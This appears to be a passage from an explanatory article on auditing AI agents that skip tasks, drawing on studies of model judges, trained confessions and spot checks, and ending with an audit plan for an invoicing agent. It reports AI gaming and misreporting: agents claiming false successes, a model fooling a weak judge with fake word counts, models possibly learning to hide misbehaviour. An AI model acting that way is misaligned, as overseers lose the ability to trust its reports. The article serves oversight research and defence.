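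The same run found that 87 of the 236 workflows had no recent activity and listed them for removal, pending review by their owners. Many may well be obsolete, but a needed job that has dropped off the schedule also shows no recent activity, as Wu discovered with his daily analysis. Owners should therefore find out why each workflow stopped before deleting it.

The fleet's overall health score rose 20 points to 90 out of 100 that week, even though a known build fault remained open after more than 90 days. The analyser also depends on having something to read. A workflow that wrongly concludes every day that it has nothing to do would leave a history with no visible errors, and GitHub's account doesn't show whether the analyser would flag it.

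### Reading traces

Reviewing traces can show where an invoice went missing between assignment and summary. Reading thousands of traces takes people far too long, so companies often have another model do it. That model reviews poorly when the agent it is checking sounds confident.

Advani gave five models the transcripts of customer-service runs and asked whether the agent had completed the task. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The highest score was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading transcripts without the agent's closing message. Giving it the full task specification didn't help.

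The judges apparently took confident wording as evidence of success. When Advani compared false successes with failures the agent had admitted, the judges consistently rated the admitted failures worse, although the agent hadn't completed the task in either case. Model judges can therefore penalize an agent like A for reporting its problem.

Advani draws a similar conclusion from AppWorld, where the best judge scored 0.54, but that test can't support it. Every run in it had failed, and the score measured whether judges could separate agents that wrote "success" from those that wrote "fail". A judge that correctly identified every run as a failure would have scored 0.5.

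A much simpler program did better on the customer-service runs. It learned which words and word pairs are typical of false successes, scored about 0.83, and took about a millisecond per run. When it flagged 10% of runs, it found 72% of the false successes, but half of its flags were wrong.

Advani reports that the best judge found only 13% of the false successes at the same 10% flag rate, but this exaggerates the simple program's advantage. The judge's figures fit a sample in which nearly half of the runs were false successes, and even a perfect judge could find only about a fifth of those by flagging 10% of runs. AUROC is a fairer comparison, and the simple program still scores higher on it.

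The program's score fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, and it needed 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind to recover most of the loss. It was also trained on agents that claimed to have done something, and nobody has tested whether it would flag a summary that doesn't mention the invoices.

Human reviewers miss faults too, but two reviewers working separately can estimate how many. Suppose one finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 6 are the same. The formula used earlier for two searches gives an estimated total of 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The reviewers have found 16 different faults, so about 4 remain unseen. With such small numbers the total is uncertain, and could plausibly be from 16 to about 25.

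As with the two searches, this estimate is too low when both reviewers tend to miss the same faults, so two models from the same family, or two people with the same checklist, are a poor pair. A trace reader and an outcome check are a better pair, because the outcome check can find a missing invoice even when the trace contains nothing about it. Two model judges can also classify the same failure differently, as happened in *MAESTRO*, so the reviewers need to agree beforehand on what counts as the same fault.

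### Asking the agent

An auditor can also ask the agent what it left undone. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train a version of GPT-5 Thinking to answer such questions honestly. After its normal answer, the model receives a system message requesting a confession. In it, the model lists everything the answer should have achieved, including implied goals, assesses whether it met each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores only the confession, so admitting a shortcut doesn't reduce the reward for the main answer.

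In one experiment, the model had to write sentences with an exact number of words and learned to fool a weak judge by putting "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. An equally weak judge scored the confessions, but the model still learned to admit the trick, and by the end of training it did so nearly every time.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI's wording implies that this is a share of all runs, so the model must have failed to confess a higher share of its violations. For example, if it had broken its instructions in 20% of runs, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

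OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realize it had made a mistake. An agent that silently skips a task because it wrongly believes a tool is missing doesn't realize its mistake either, so it can't confess to it.

The format could still help. If B had to report on every assigned task, it could honestly write that it hadn't sent the invoices because it had no tool for it. The explanation would be wrong, but the operator would learn that the invoices hadn't been sent. This fails if B doesn't count the invoices among its goals. Similarly, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that a model may answer honestly when asked but not volunteer what nobody thought to ask about. They recommend using confessions alongside the model's written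 reasoning, which has no fixed format and may reveal problems that the form doesn't cover.

Their follow-up also suggests that training improved the confessions more than it changed the model's honesty. When misbehaviour had occurred, the trained model was more likely to name the goal it had failed to meet, while the untrained model more often said it was unsure.

Other studies have trained models to report on themselves in different ways. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, 2026) tested whether training a model to admit small errors also leads it to admit hidden goals. In the training examples, the model answers a school-level question correctly or incorrectly, then states truthfully whether the answer was right. Questioning the trained model detected hidden goals with a score of 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0 for the untrained model. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an honest reviewer in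 a separate set of weights that is switched off while the model does its main work, so training the reviewer can't change how the agent behaves. Both methods look for information that a model has but doesn't reveal, which is a different problem from B's.

Questioning can also produce false admissions. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B confessed to four traits that nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations, in response to 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so for at most 2.5%. A yes to "Did you skip any invoices?" may therefore be weak evidence until someone checks the server.

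Asking an agent how sure it is may mislead an auditor. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that models from four families expressed more confidence in fabricated answers than in correct ones. An auditor who investigated only the uncertain answers would therefore tend to check correct answers and miss fabricated ones. It is safer to ask for facts that the auditor can check, such as the record number of each invoice.

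Operators should be careful how they use honest answers. Center for AI Safety's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* warns that confessions may lose their value if developers use them to train away bad behaviour, because that could favour models that hide it. An ordinary company that replaces whichever agent reports the most faults faces a milder version of this problem.

### Cost, alarm fatigue and empty forms

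Doing all of this for every agent would take more effort than many skipped tasks justify. The outcome check should come first, starting with tasks that would do serious harm if skipped and whose absence is hard to notice, such as sending invoices. A weekly report that ten people read is a lower priority because somebody will ask for it if it doesn't arrive. Probes can run after a change to a model, tool or settings file, when new faults are most likely, with a few at random times in between.

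Alarm fatigue is a more serious objection, because people who receive too many false alarms stop reading them. If a company has 1,000 agent runs a day and uses Advani's simple program to flag 10%, staff will get 100 flags, of which about 50 are false. Reviewing all 100 at five minutes each takes more than eight hours. Flagging 5% halves the work and raises the share of correct flags to 72%, but the program then finds only half of the false successes. Where an outcome check exists, it should be applied automatically to each flagged run, so that staff see only those with a missing or wrong record.

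If agents send thirty messages a day saying that all is well, people will soon stop reading them. A program should check these nil reports and alert a human only when one is late, incomplete or inconsistent with the records.

An agent may also learn to fill in a form without doing the checks behind it. Random spot checks can catch this. If an agent falsely reports no problems every day and the operator verifies a random tenth of its reports, the operator has a 95% chance of catching a false one within 29 days. Verifying every report that concerns money would catch a false one the day it is filed, and would take little work if a program does the comparison.

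### Auditing agent B

The company in the invoice example has repaired A's settings file and closed the ticket. B's record shows no problems, but B has sent no invoices. The company could audit B as follows.

1. Save copies of B's settings, memory and traces before anyone questions B or changes anything, because B may write new notes during the audit.

2. List the invoices due from the sales records, and compare them with the invoicing server. Use an account with full read access, not B's own. The company now knows which invoices are missing and can have a person send them.

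3. Search B's traces for those orders. If the orders never appear, the fault lies with the orchestrator. If they appear without a call to the invoicing tool, B dropped them. If there was a call and an error, the next place to look is the tool.

4. Compare B's settings file with A's corrected copy, C's copy and the original, and compare all four with the tools that the agents really have. The false line should turn up here.

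5. Ask B to list its assigned tasks, with a record number or a reason for each. Then run the ordinary probe and the direct probe on a test customer, in that order, because using the tool on instruction might change what B does next.

6. Correct the line in the original file and in every copy, including C's, remove any note about invoices from the agents' memories, and restart them. Repeat the ordinary probe several times with each agent and check the server after each one.

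7. Find out where the false line came from, and test whatever else came from the same source. If the file is also wrong about refunds, the company needs a list of refunds due, and the audit returns to step 2.

8. Run the comparison of orders and invoices every day from now on. After a few weeks, plant several false limits in B's settings, with test customers only, and count how many B reports. If B reports none, the company should stop treating its silence as a sign of health and rely on the daily comparison.
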